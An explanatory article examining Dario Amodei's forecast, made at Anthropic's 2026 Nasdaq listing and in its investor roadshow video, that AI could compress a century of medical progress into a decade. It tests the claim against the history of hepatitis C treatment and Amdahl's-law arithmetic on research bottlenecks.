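# Dario Amodei's Nasdaq forecast that AI will compress a century of medical progress into a decade

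## What Amodei said at the Nasdaq debut and in the IPO video

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company that develops Claude, a family of AI models that answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Seven former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021 and said they would put safety first. The company's shares began trading on the Nasdaq stock exchange in New York on 19 November 2026. At the debut, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that sufficiently powerful AI, working with humans, could compress a century of scientific and medical progress into a decade. He had gone further in a video for investors released nine days earlier, saying that cancer, Alzheimer's disease, heart disease and mental illness would be relics of the past in less than ten years. The two statements differ in almost every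 way that matters for testing them, though they are easily confused.

Amodei came to AI from the life sciences. According to ABC News' *Who is Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic?* (2026), he earned a doctorate in biophysics at Princeton, then held a fellowship at Stanford's medical school, where he applied machine learning to biomedical data. He later worked at Google Brain, which was Google's AI laboratory at the time, and at OpenAI, where he was vice president of research and helped lead the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the forerunners of ChatGPT. His sister Daniela Amodei, also one of Anthropic's seven founders, is the company's president.

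The listing was the largest initial public offering (IPO), or first sale of a company's shares to the general public, on record. Anthropic and some of its existing shareholders offered 980 million shares at 83 dollars each, worth about 81.3 billion dollars, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Reaffirms AI Safety Pledge as Shares Begin Nasdaq Trading* (2026). SpaceX had raised 75 billion in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026). Singh (2026), in *At Anthropic’s $81 Billion Nasdaq Debut, Dario Amodei Spoke About His Father*, reports that Anthropic had first indicated a price of 70 to 78 dollars, and that the company was due about 79.4 billion dollars of the proceeds before fees. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, reports that a further 26 billion came from a private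 placement, a sale to selected investors that included Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia. The first public trade was at 111.50 dollars, 34 per cent above the offer price, which valued Anthropic at more than 2 trillion dollars. The price slipped during the day, and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, gives a closing market value of 1.75 trillion.

### The speech before the opening bell

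Amodei spoke shortly before he rang the exchange's ceremonial opening bell. Anthropic had sold its shares to investors in the offering the day before. The company shared his remarks afterwards, and EconoTimes cites a transcript that the technology news site TechCrunch published. Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?* mainly covers the medical part of his remarks.

In Open Magazine's paraphrase, Amodei forecast that "sufficiently powerful" AI "working alongside humans" could bring about in ten years the advances in science and medicine that would otherwise take a hundred. "Sufficiently powerful" leaves open whether such AI exists yet. In earlier writing, Amodei used "powerful AI" for systems that outdo top human experts in most fields, work on their own for long periods and run in very many copies. He gave no year in the speech for when such systems would arrive.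 Because the forecast describes AI working with humans, a drug that researchers develop with heavy help from AI would support it, and the objection that AI cannot produce medicines unaided does not contradict it.

Because Amodei said "could", no outcome would strictly disprove the forecast, since a decade of ordinary progress would not prove that faster progress had been impossible. Testing it requires reading it as a slightly stronger claim, roughly that a speed-up of this size is a realistic prospect given AI of that kind. A hundred years of progress in ten means ten times the earlier pace, averaged over the decade. The forecast covers science as well as medicine, although Amodei's examples and personal story were medical. He told the audience that he and his sister had lost their father to a disease for which a treatment arrived only a few years later.

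As evidence, Amodei cited scientists who use Claude. He said researchers in protein folding, drug design, cancer genetics and clinical trial administration were finding that it helped them do their work in a fraction of the time they would have needed a few years ago. Speeding up particular tasks is still far from speeding up the output of a whole field, which is what he forecast. If one step in a process takes years whatever happens elsewhere, speeding up the other steps saves only the time those steps used to take. In medicine, the obvious candidate for such a bottleneck is testing treatments in people. Three of the four fields Amodei listed belong mostly to the work before that testing. The fourth, trial administration, is part of the testing stage, but faster organisation and paperwork does not itself shorten the wait to see whether patients live longer.

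Amodei acknowledged that "at this point, all we have are early results" and that experiments and clinical trials "will still take time". But he also said that AI could substantially accelerate both. So his position in the speech was that human testing will stay slower than the rest of the work but can go much faster than it does now. A tenfold gain over a decade depends on that acceleration. If a new treatment still took most of ten years to pass through its trials, very little of what AI discovered after the first year or two could reach patients within the decade.

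The speech that included the forecast was largely about danger. Amodei named misuse, economic disruption and loss of human control as risks, and promised to slow the training and release of models for as long as safety required. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) quotes him telling the audience that how AI turns out depends enormously on whether its developers are "obsessed with safety". He presented the medical forecast as his hope for what would happen if they got it right.

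### The roadshow video

A roadshow is a round of presentations in which a company's managers try to persuade investors to buy into an offering. Anthropic recorded and released one that runs about 42 minutes. US rules encourage such releases by requiring a company selling ordinary shares to the public for the first time to either file a recorded roadshow with the regulator or let anyone watch a version of it. This helps explain how a presentation for investors ended up circulating on social media.

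In the sentence that drew the most attention, Amodei listed cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness and said that "these will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". The quotation appears in TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026) and, with trivial differences, in Ramesh's *Anthropic CEO predicts AI could help cure major diseases within 10 years* (2026). He also said that "if we do this right, we can create an age of miracles", in which humanity would solve problems that had eluded it for millennia. From this he argued that the company that gets the risks right will be the one that society trusts and licenses to build the benefits. For an investor, this makes safety a commercial advantage rather than a cost, and the prospect of ending four major groups of diseases suggests how large the returns might be.

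Ramesh says the video came out on 10 November. TechSpot, in an article published on 12 November, said it came out "yesterday", which would be the 11th. That cannot be right, because the article's discussion of the video includes posts dated 10 November. The likeliest explanation is that TechSpot's writer drafted the article on the 11th, so "yesterday" meant the 10th. Either way, the video was out nine days before the speech and eight days before Anthropic sold its shares, while investors were still deciding whether to buy.

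### How the two statements differ

The clearest difference between the speech and the video is how certain Amodei sounded. He said in the speech that AI "could" bring about the faster decade, and in the video that the diseases "will be" relics. He softened the video's claims a little by putting "I think" in front of the deadline and by making the age of miracles depend on doing things right. It seems fair to apply that condition to the diseases too, since he was describing the same future. But "I think" only qualifies his confidence, so he was still predicting that the diseases will be relics in less than ten years.

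The two predictions also differ in scope. The Nasdaq forecast concerns overall progress in science and medicine, which can be large even if some areas disappoint. A decade that brought a malaria vaccine that works nearly every time and cures for dozens of inherited disorders, but no great change in dementia, might well count as a century's progress. The prediction in the video would still be wrong, because it requires success in all four areas. One of the four, mental illness, includes disorders with little in common, from phobias to schizophrenia.

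Amodei listed the four diseases in the video. Open Magazine reports the forecast in the speech without that list, and mentions disease only in connection with his father's illness and cancer genetics, a field where Amodei said researchers use Claude. So when an article attaches the four diseases to the Nasdaq ceremony, its writer has most likely joined a phrase from the 10 November video to the 19 November event. The two are easy to confuse because they share a speaker, an offering and a ten-year span, and the headlines add to the confusion. Ramesh's reduces the video to a claim that AI "could help cure" major diseases, which sounds much more like the speech, while TechSpot's turns the same sentence from the video into a promise.

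The starting dates also differ, and this may be the difference that matters most in practice. The video's period had started by 10 November 2026, so "less than a decade" means that it ends before 10 November 2036. In the speech, Amodei tied the decade to sufficiently powerful AI, so the natural reading is that it begins once such AI exists and scientists have put it to work. If that happened in 2028, the decade would run to 2038. If it happened in 2033, nobody could show that the forecast was wrong before 2043. Amodei also promised to slow down when safety requires it. A delay in building more powerful models would push back the speech's decade without making the forecast wrong, but it would leave less time to meet the video's fixed deadline.

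Neither statement includes a measure of success. Progress has no natural unit, and counting newly approved medicines could lead to a quite different conclusion about the same ten years than counting the years of life that patients gain. "A century's worth" also needs a baseline, which could be the century just past or the one that would have followed without AI. "Relics of the past" is also ambiguous. Smallpox is a relic in the strict sense, since the last natural case was in 1977. Scurvy is one only in a weaker sense, because doctors still see it but can cure it cheaply. For cancer, the strict sense would mean no new cases anywhere. The weaker sense would mean that anyone who falls ill and can get to a hospital could be reliably cured, with the disease permanently gone and no further treatment needed. Holding a cancer in check for years with daily tablets would be an enormous gain for patients,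 but it would not meet either definition.

The forecast in the speech could come true while the prediction in the video failed. The hundred years before the speech brought antibiotics, organ transplants and nearly all of today's cancer drugs, yet every condition on Amodei's list persisted. Another century's worth of progress, delivered quickly, might or might not end them. It is much harder to picture the video's prediction proving right and the speech's forecast wrong. Evidence that cancer will not end by 2036 therefore counts only modestly against the tenfold claim, and evidence that research has sped up, even a great deal, falls well short of supporting the video's prediction.

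### What Anthropic put in its filing

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement, Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal securities regulator. The main part of the form is the prospectus, which buyers are supposed to rely on. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) dates from 26 October, fifteen days before the video.

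It contains a version of the medical claim, which Turner (2026) quotes in *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology*. Anthropic wrote that it believed AI would profoundly accelerate progress in biology and medicine, "potentially curing diseases that have plagued humanity for millennia", such as cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease, rare genetic diseases and the major infectious diseases. Anthropic presented the acceleration as a firm belief and the cures as a possibility. The sentence doesn't include a deadline or a tenfold figure, and it doesn't list mental illness among the diseases.

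The video seems to make a bolder version of the filing's claim. Both name three of the same diseases and refer to millennia, but the video changes "potentially curing" to "will be relics", adds a deadline, and replaces genetic and infectious diseases with mental illness. That substitution, if anything, makes the claim harder to meet, because many infections are already curable and many inherited disorders have a known faulty gene to target. The speech is closer to the filing. In both, the main claim is about the rate of progress, and neither Amodei nor Anthropic commits to the end of any disease by any date. The filing's wording comes from its first version, which Anthropic could amend until the sale.

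Readers of the S-1 disagree about how bold it is. Turner took it as proof that Anthropic's ambitions for biology go far beyond helping scientists write code and summarise papers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had nearly the opposite impression, of a company that wanted to keep its grand mission while sounding as normal as possible, and that played down the dangers of its technology. Both readings can be right, because many lawyers review filings of this kind, which can make the language about both hopes and fears more cautious.

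All of this material is promotional, most plainly the video, and Amodei had a personal stake in how it was received. ABC News reports that each of the seven founders held between 3.6 and 3.7 per cent of the company's voting common shares. At the price range Anthropic first announced, each expected to sell about $250 million of shares and keep more than $17 billion. This doesn't make the prediction false, but it is a reason to give it no more weight than the arguments for it deserve.

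Securities law gives Amodei some reason not to exaggerate, though less than one might expect. When Anthropic announced its draft filing in June 2026, it said it would make any offer only under the registration requirements of the Securities Act of 1933. That Act lets buyers sue over a materially false or misleading statement in a registration statement, a prospectus or a seller's spoken pitch. In 1995 Congress gave companies some protection for forecasts that come with suitable warnings, but it excluded initial public offerings. However, the US Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a sincere opinion in a registration statement does not become untrue merely because events prove it wrong, although a company can mislead by omitting important facts about the opinion's basis. Courts also tend to dismiss suits over vague optimism because they think no reasonable investor relies on it. Amodei's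 phrase "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade" might well escape liability on both grounds. The law is therefore some reason to think he believes what he said in the video, but hardly any reason to think he is right.

Some of the basis for the prediction was public by then. In a company update on 27 October, the day after the filing, Anthropic announced research partnerships with six organisations that develop medicines. It also announced drug discovery programmes of its own, some of them on rare childhood diseases such as forms of muscular dystrophy. Ramesh notes that the company acknowledged most of this work was still preclinical, the stage of laboratory and animal studies before patients receive a treatment.

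## The death of Amodei's father and the history of hepatitis C treatment

At Nasdaq, Amodei said that a treatment had come a few years too late for his father, Riccardo. The remark led Singh to ask shareholders and patients how much of that time Anthropic can help a scientist save. According to one account, Riccardo had hepatitis C, a viral infection of the liver. If that is right, Singh's question can be answered at least roughly, because nearly every step towards the cure has a well-documented date.

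### The story in Amodei's interviews

Amodei told the story most fully in 2025 to the technology journalist Alex Kantrowitz, who published a profile of him in Big Technology and a long interview on the podcast of the same name. His father, Riccardo, had trained as a leathersmith. According to a profile in Bloomberg Businessweek, Riccardo grew up an orphan in Italy, and chronic health problems forced him to stop working while his son was a child. He died in 2006 after a long illness. Dario Amodei, who until then had cared almost only about mathematics and physics, switched from theoretical physics to biology in his graduate studies at Princeton to work on human disease.

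Kantrowitz writes that within four years, a breakthrough took the illness from 50 per cent fatal to 95 per cent curable. Amodei said that whoever worked on the cure had saved a lot of people but "could have saved even more". Jade Wang, who dated Amodei in the early 2010s, told Kantrowitz that those few years were the difference between his father most likely dying and most likely living.

At Princeton, Amodei studied the retina, where he could hope to record the activity of every cell in a network. The existing instruments frustrated him so much that he co-invented a better sensor. Bloomberg Businessweek reports that the slow pace was what bothered him most about laboratory work. He then studied proteins in and around tumours at Stanford, and came to think that biology was "beyond human scale", with problems that would take hundreds or thousands of researchers to understand. AI seemed to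 him the only technology that could fill that gap.

凤凰网's *Claude创始人的魔幻半生* (2026), a profile on a Chinese news portal, adds that Amodei himself had testicular cancer in 2014 and recovered after chemotherapy. The profile says the experience led him to ask whether he should build a tool to speed up all of science instead of spending his life on one disease. The illness can't have been his whole reason for turning to AI, since Kantrowitz reports that he experimented with machine learning at Stanford before joining the Chinese search company Baidu that November.

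At Nasdaq, Amodei told the story to support a forecast. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that in the podcast interview he used it to answer people who call him a "doomer" intent on slowing AI down. His point was that he understands the harm that delay causes.

### How firm the details are

It is fairly certain that Amodei's father, Riccardo, died in 2006. Kantrowitz and Lichtenberg both give that year, but Lichtenberg was reporting on Kantrowitz's podcast, so they count as one source. 凤凰网 also gives 2006 and says Amodei was 23. Bloomberg Businessweek says Riccardo died when his son was a teenager, which would mean 2003 at the latest, since Amodei was born in 1983. But the same profile says Amodei finished his first degree in 2006 and then turned to biology, which fits a death in 2006 better than one several years earlier.

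The name of the disease is much less certain, because only 凤凰网 gives it. Its article draws on a New York Times profile for which Amodei declined an interview, but does not say whether the name came from there. The article also says that doctors at the time relied on two drugs, interferon and ribavirin, which cured about 40 to 50 per cent of patients. That is accurate for hepatitis C, and it matches Lichtenberg's article, where the cure rate rises from 50 per cent to roughly 95. But the match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Amodei's percentages had been public for more than a year, and anyone guessing the disease from them would probably have chosen hepatitis C.

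Two details count against hepatitis C. Kantrowitz calls the illness rare, but around three million Americans had chronic hepatitis C in the early 2000s. The dates also fit poorly, as the history below shows. Hepatitis C is still the most likely candidate, but neither Amodei nor anyone in his family appears to have confirmed it publicly. The disease is worth studying here even if Amodei's father had a different illness, because very few chronic illnesses have gone from having no known cause to being reliably curable within one working lifetime.

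### From an unknown virus to a cure

By the mid-1970s doctors could test blood for hepatitis A and hepatitis B. In 1975 Harvey Alter and his colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health reported that most of their patients who developed hepatitis after a blood transfusion had neither. They called this "non-A, non-B hepatitis". Three years later researchers passed it to chimpanzees through patients' blood, which showed that it was infectious, but nobody could see the virus or grow it.

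Michael Houghton's group at Chiron, a Californian biotechnology company, eventually found it without doing either. They took genetic material from the blood of an infected chimpanzee, cut it into fragments and put these into bacteria, so that each colony made protein from one fragment. Then they exposed about a million colonies to a patient's serum, hoping that antibodies against the unknown virus would stick to any viral protein. One colony carried a fragment of the virus. The group published the discovery in April 1989, and blood banks began screening donations the following year.

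Doctors began treating hepatitis C before the virus had been identified. In 1986 Jay Hoofnagle and colleagues gave ten patients interferon, a protein that the body makes to fight viruses, and saw the signs of liver damage recede in most of them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved interferon for hepatitis C in 1991. In a large trial published in 1998, it cured 6 per cent of patients after six months of injections and 13 per cent after a year. Adding ribavirin, an antiviral pill that the FDA approved for this use in 1998, raised the one-year cure rate to 38 per cent. Switching to a longer-acting interferon, available from 2001, raised it to about 55 per cent. This combination was the best treatment available in 2006. It often meant 48 weeks of injections, with fever, anaemia and sometimes severe depression, and it cured fewer than half of patients with genotype 1, the most common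 strain in the United States.

Better drugs had to attack the virus itself, but the virus Houghton's group had identified would not multiply in a dish, so chemists had no quick way to see whether a compound stopped it. In 1999, Ralf Bartenschlager, Volker Lohmann and colleagues in Mainz largely solved this problem by building a shortened version of the virus's genetic material, called a replicon, that copied itself inside human liver tumour cells. Drug companies could then add a compound to the cells and measure whether the copying slowed. Three groups grew the complete virus for the first time in 2005, using a strain that Takaji Wakita had isolated from a Japanese patient.

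Drugs that block the virus's own enzymes are called direct-acting antivirals. An early one, ciluprevir, sharply reduced the virus in patients within two days in results published in 2003, but its maker dropped it after finding heart damage in monkeys. The first to reach the market were telaprevir and boceprevir, both in May 2011. Patients took either drug with interferon and ribavirin. In the main trials, about 75 per cent of previously untreated genotype 1 patients were free of the virus after telaprevir and about 65 per cent after boceprevir.

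Chemists at a small company, Pharmasset, had meanwhile made sofosbuvir in 2007. Volunteers first took a form of it in 2009, and the FDA approved it in December 2013. Taken with the two older drugs for 12 weeks, it cured 90 per cent of patients. In October 2014 the FDA approved a single daily pill that combined sofosbuvir with a second antiviral, ledipasvir. Patients no longer needed interferon, and cure rates in the main trials were 94 to 99 per cent. A 2016 successor worked against all the major strains.

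### Amodei's figures against the dates

His percentages are about right if 50 per cent means the chance of a cure, as it does in Lichtenberg's version, but 50 per cent is too high as a death rate. The World Health Organization (WHO) puts the risk of cirrhosis, or severe scarring of the liver, at 15 to 30 per cent within 20 years of chronic infection, and not everyone with cirrhosis dies of it. "50 per cent fatal" may be short for saying that treatment failed half the time, which could have been fatal for a man already very ill.

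"Three or four years" is harder to reconcile. Three or four years from 2006 is 2009 or 2010, but the first direct-acting antivirals came on the market five years after Riccardo Amodei's death, and the 95 per cent cure came eight years after it. Amodei may have been counting to the drugs' discovery rather than their sale. Sofosbuvir existed by 2007 and was in human trials by 2009, the year researchers published trials in which telaprevir cured more than 60 per cent of patients. Someone following the field would have known by then that the disease was about to become curable. Amodei was also recalling the death in conversation almost twenty years later, so he may have been imprecise. The remaining possibility is that 凤凰网 named the wrong disease.

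If the disease was hepatitis C and Amodei was counting to the discovery, the years he left out were mostly years of human trials, the stage his forecast depends on most.

### What a tenfold speed-up would have changed

Suppose everything before human testing had gone ten times faster, while the trials and the regulator's review took as long as they did. The calculation below is in whole calendar years.

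| Stage | Dates | Years taken | Years if only ideas and laboratory work speed up tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the virus | 1975–1989 | 14 | 1.4 |
| Getting it to copy itself in cells | 1989–1999 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Designing drugs, up to sofosbuvir | 1999–2007 | 8 | 0.8 |
| Testing sofosbuvir in cells and animals | 2007–2009 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Human trials and approval, up to the one-pill cure | 2009–2014 | 5 | 5.0 |
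| **Total** | **1975–2014** | **39** | **8.4** |

The cure would have arrived in 1983, about 31 years early. But the whole process would have sped up less than fivefold, because the trials would still have taken five years. Their share of the total time would have risen from about an eighth to well over half. A tenfold speedup overall would have required cutting the trials to six months.

The result depends heavily on when the faster pace begins. If it had begun in 1989, with the virus already identified, the cure would have come in 1996, 18 years early. If it had begun in 1999, with the replicon available, the cure would have come in 2005, nine years early and just before Riccardo Amodei died, but the overall speedup would have been only two and a half times. Faster discovery helps less with a disease whose biology scientists already understand well.

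Researchers spent most of the time before the trials developing methods. By 1978 they knew they were looking for an infectious agent, and they had samples that contained it. After 1989 they knew roughly what sort of drug they wanted, and from the mid-1990s they had similar HIV drugs to imitate. But for 24 years they lacked first a way to find the virus and then a way to grow it. New ideas mattered most in the eight years leading to sofosbuvir. Pharmasset's chemists noticed that liver cells turned one of the company's earlier drugs into a by-product that, once activated, could powerfully block the virus. Cells would not activate the by-product itself, so it was useless as a medicine. The chemists modified it so that it could enter liver cells and bypass the missing activation step.

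So an AI that only proposed hypotheses would have helped less than the table implies. To achieve the table's speed-up, it would have had to invent laboratory techniques or make experiments succeed sooner, and some of those experiments involved infecting chimpanzees and waiting for them to fall ill. In 1975 the gene-cloning methods that Houghton's group later used were barely two years old. The stages also overlapped. Trials of ciluprevir and telaprevir ran during the years that the table assigns to drug design, and chemists learned from them that blocking the virus's enzymes worked in people and that the virus soon became resistant to a single drug. Even with faster laboratory work, chemists would have had to wait for those results. 1983 is best read as a limit that no real speed-up of the laboratory work would have reached.

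The trials, however, were unusually quick. Treatment took 12 weeks, and doctors count a patient as cured if a blood test finds no virus 12 weeks after the last pill. This test result is a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the outcomes patients care about. It is an excellent one in hepatitis C because the virus rarely returns after that, so researchers did not have to wait decades to see who developed liver cancer. For diseases without such a test, the five years in the table would be longer, and faster discovery would make less difference to the total.

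None of this undermines the personal point in Amodei's story, because a speed-up far below tenfold would have been enough to have the one-pill cure ready by 2006. If trials had been just as slow, researchers would have needed a finished drug by 2001, 12 years after they identified the virus. They actually took 20 years, so they would have had to work about two-thirds faster.

### A cure without an end to the disease

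Gilead Sciences, which had bought Pharmasset for about 11 billion dollars, priced sofosbuvir at 84,000 dollars for a 12-week course, or 1,000 dollars a pill. The combination with ledipasvir cost 94,500 dollars. Many American states responded by limiting treatment under Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, to patients whose livers were already badly scarred. Some also required months of abstinence from drugs and alcohol. A Senate Finance Committee investigation concluded in 2015 that Gilead had set the price to maximise revenue even though it expected many patients to go without treatment.

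Prices then fell sharply. Gilead licensed Indian manufacturers to sell cheap copies in 91 developing countries, and by the early 2020s a course could cost as little as 60 dollars in poorer countries. By then the harder problem was finding the patients. Hepatitis C can go unnoticed for decades, and a diagnosis usually takes two tests, one for antibodies and another for the virus itself. People can drop out between the tests or before starting treatment. Researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that only about a third of Americans whose infection appeared in one large laboratory company's records between 2013 and 2022 had cleared the virus.

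The WHO's *Global hepatitis report 2024* estimated that 50 million people were living with hepatitis C in 2022, eight years after the one-pill cure. About 242,000 people died of it that year and roughly a million caught it. Only 36 per cent of those infected had been diagnosed. About 12.5 million people had received the new drugs since 2015, around a fifth of those who needed them. That is around 1.5 million treatments a year, not much more than the number of new infections. There is no vaccine, and a cured patient can catch the virus again.

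Treatment can reach patients much faster, as it did in Egypt. The country once had one of the highest infection rates in the world, largely because health workers reused needles in a mass treatment campaign against a parasitic disease from the 1950s to the 1980s. The government negotiated a price of about 900 dollars a course in 2014, then had local companies make the drugs for far less. In 2018 and 2019 it tested nearly 50 million people in seven months and offered everyone who had the virus free treatment, with essentially the same pills that most of the world's patients had still not received. According to the WHO, the share of Egyptians infected fell from 10 per cent to 0.38 per cent in just over a decade.

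## The reasoning behind a tenfold speed-up

Amodei (2024) made the argument for this compression two years before the Nasdaq speech, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay on what could go well with AI. He argued that a handful of discoveries drive much of the progress in biology and that a shortage of talent holds them back. AI could supply the talent, and most other progress in medicine would follow. He guessed that biologists could then get through the next 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten, and called this the "compressed 21st century". He described his method as semi-analytical guesswork that would probably prove wrong in the details.

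### What powerful AI would have to be

The essay defines powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology. It would run as millions of copies, each thinking ten to a hundred times faster than a human. It would have no body, but it could do anything a remote worker can do on a computer, including running laboratory equipment and robots or telling people which experiments to do. Amodei summarizes this as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

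Much of the argument depends on Amodei's definition of AI as a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, invents methods and directs the work, as the head of a laboratory directs graduate students. Many biologists doubt that AI can do more than analyse the data they already have, and Amodei calls this the most common misunderstanding of his view. If AI turns out to be only a very good analyst, the forecast fails by his own reasoning.

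Amodei doesn't think intelligence is enough by itself. He gives the example of an air force, where hiring more pilots hardly helps once the planes run out. He wants to know the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much faster a task goes when the people or machines doing it get smarter. In biology, he names several other things that could limit progress. Cells take days or weeks to grow, animal studies take months, and human studies can take years or decades. Good data are scarce, because measurements rarely isolate one effect from thousands of others. Living things are so complex that it is hard to change one part predictably. Rules and bureaucracy also slow down clinical trials.

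### Why a few discoveries matter so much

Amodei estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, usually a tool for measuring or intervening in living things, and that these discoveries account for more than half of all progress. His examples include CRISPR, which cuts DNA at a chosen place, and CAR-T, a treatment that re-engineers a patient's immune cells to attack cancer. He thinks that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast.

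The history of hepatitis C fits the first part of this well, since for 24 years researchers lacked first a way to find the virus and then a way to grow it. But "more than half" isn't enough for a tenfold gain. If half of progress came ten times as fast and the other half came at the old pace, the total would rise 5.5-fold. The tenfold figure also depends on Amodei's assumption that nearly everything else in biology and medicine follows from the big discoveries, for which he gives much less support.

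Amodei gives three reasons for thinking talent is the constraint. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck. Successful projects are often small and poorly funded. And many discoveries could have been made years earlier. The first reason is weaker than it looks, because a scientist with one famous discovery also gets more money, better students and a more receptive audience for later work.

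Amodei's main example of a late discovery is CRISPR. He writes that biologists had known of this part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. However, the Japanese researchers who reported the repeated sequences in 1987 did not know what they were for. In the mid-2000s, Francisco Mojica and others matched the DNA between the repeats to viral DNA, which suggested an immune system. Experiments confirmed this in 2007 and the editing tool followed in 2012, so scientists took about five years to turn a system they understood into a tool. For part of the time before 2007, they had too few sequenced viruses to find a match, and greater intelligence would not have supplied the sequences. But Mojica also spent more than a year trying to get a journal to publish his finding, which is the sort of delay Amodei complains about.

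He also cites AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as proof that AI can beat decades of human modelling. It did, but it learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out one by one since the 1950s. Its success is therefore good evidence that AI can get far more out of existing data, but weaker evidence of what AI can do in fields where nobody has collected the data.

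Amodei thinks most of the major discoveries don't depend on one another, so scientists could pursue hundreds at once. But some must wait for others, and experiments have to be repeated a minimum number of times, with each run taking a minimum amount of time. He is therefore very sceptical of a century of progress in one year. He is more open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten, though that rate is at least as high, because more projects can run side by side in that time even if none of them goes any faster.

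### When the ten years begin

Amodei's "5-10 year clock" starts when powerful AI arrives. In his October 2024 essay, he thought that could happen as early as 2026 or take much longer. On what he called an aggressive timeline, his list of medical advances would be complete seven to twelve years after the essay, between late 2031 and late 2036.

By Amodei's account, the period of faster medical progress, which begins when powerful AI arrives, had still not started in the first half of 2026. In January, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that powerful AI could be one or two years away, or considerably further. In June, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that it would probably arrive if AI kept improving with computing power for "only a year or two longer". The period would then start in 2027 or 2028 and end between 2032 and 2038.

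Amodei left out the condition as he repeated the forecast. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO预言：癌症、心脏病等或在10年内成为历史* (2026) traces the forecast through an interview on CBS's *60 Minutes* that aired in November 2025. There he spoke of AI working with the best scientists to make medicine advance ten times as fast, and of possibly doubling the human lifespan. His 2024 essay had already raised the idea of a longer lifespan, but conceded that it might be impossible to confirm within the ten years. In September 2026 he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, apparently counting from the present. Mion's *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (2026) reported it in much the same way.

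The investor video in November also left out the condition, which Amodei later restored in his Nasdaq speech. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) pointed out two days after the video that the original timeline had depended on such AI arriving first, and that the essay had set different goals for the four diseases. The video's deadline, November 2036, is almost exactly the end of the essay's aggressive timeline. Amodei had therefore presented his fast scenario as the expected one, even though his own estimate for powerful AI had since slipped by a year or two.

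### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

Suppose a process takes one unit of time. A share *s* of the work speeds up by a factor *k*, so it now takes *s/k*, while the rest still takes 1 − *s*. The speed-up of the whole is the old time divided by the new:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s/k*)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who used the reasoning in 1967 to argue that adding processors to a computer would help less than people hoped.

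| Share of the work that speeds up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | 1,000 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 91.0 | 100 |

If AI can speed up only half of the work, the whole process can at most double in speed, however good the AI is. If it can speed up 90 per cent, the overall gain can approach tenfold, but would reach it only if the accelerated work took no time. For a tenfold gain overall, AI has to speed up at least 91 per cent of the work if it makes that work 100 times faster, and all of it if it makes the work only ten times faster.

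In the hepatitis C example, work before human trials took 34 of the 39 years, or 87 per cent. If that discovery and laboratory work had been instant, the whole process would have been 7.8 times faster, still short of ten. But the example can also support Amodei's forecast. If the same work had gone 100 times faster, cutting the trials from five years to about three and a half would have been enough for a tenfold gain. Once discovery is fast enough, a modest improvement in the slow steps saves more time than speeding up discovery any further.

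### Ways around the slow steps

That is roughly what Amodei expects. He thinks the slow steps will limit AI heavily at first, and that AI will find ways around them over time. It might develop tests on cells that replace some animal experiments, or design experiments so well that two rounds answer what used to take five. It might also improve the trial system, or predict a drug's effects in people more accurately, so that fewer trials fail.

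Amodei blames much of the slowness of clinical trials on drugs that barely work. If a cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, researchers need a huge study to tell whether it is worth taking. A drug that works very well needs fewer patients and gets through regulators faster. He is right about the number of patients, which falls roughly with the square of the size of the effect, so a drug with three times the effect needs about a ninth as many. But a smaller trial isn't always shorter. In a five-year trial of dementia prevention, a very effective drug may show its benefit early, but researchers still have to wait until untreated people start to decline.

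Amodei's example of speed is the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which he says took nine months to approve and could have taken two. Conditions favoured these vaccines. The virus was spreading so fast that trials with tens of thousands of volunteers recorded enough infections to judge the vaccines within a few months, and governments paid for factories before the results were in. Regulators also granted only emergency authorisation in late 2020, and full US approval came in August 2021.

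He puts the delay for a very effective drug at about a year from start to finish, and adds that many drugs could go through at once. Parallel work partly gets around the formula above, which measures how long one project takes, not how many finish each year. If a new treatment takes *L* years to get from discovery to patients, and discoveries come *r* times as fast from the first day of the decade, patients receive older discoveries at the ordinary pace for *L* years, then new ones at *r* times that pace for the remaining 10 − *L* years. A century of progress in ten years therefore requires *L* + *r*(10 − *L*) = 100. Discovery must go 11 times as fast with Amodei's one-year delay, 19 times as fast with a five-year delay, and 46 times as fast with an eight-year delay.

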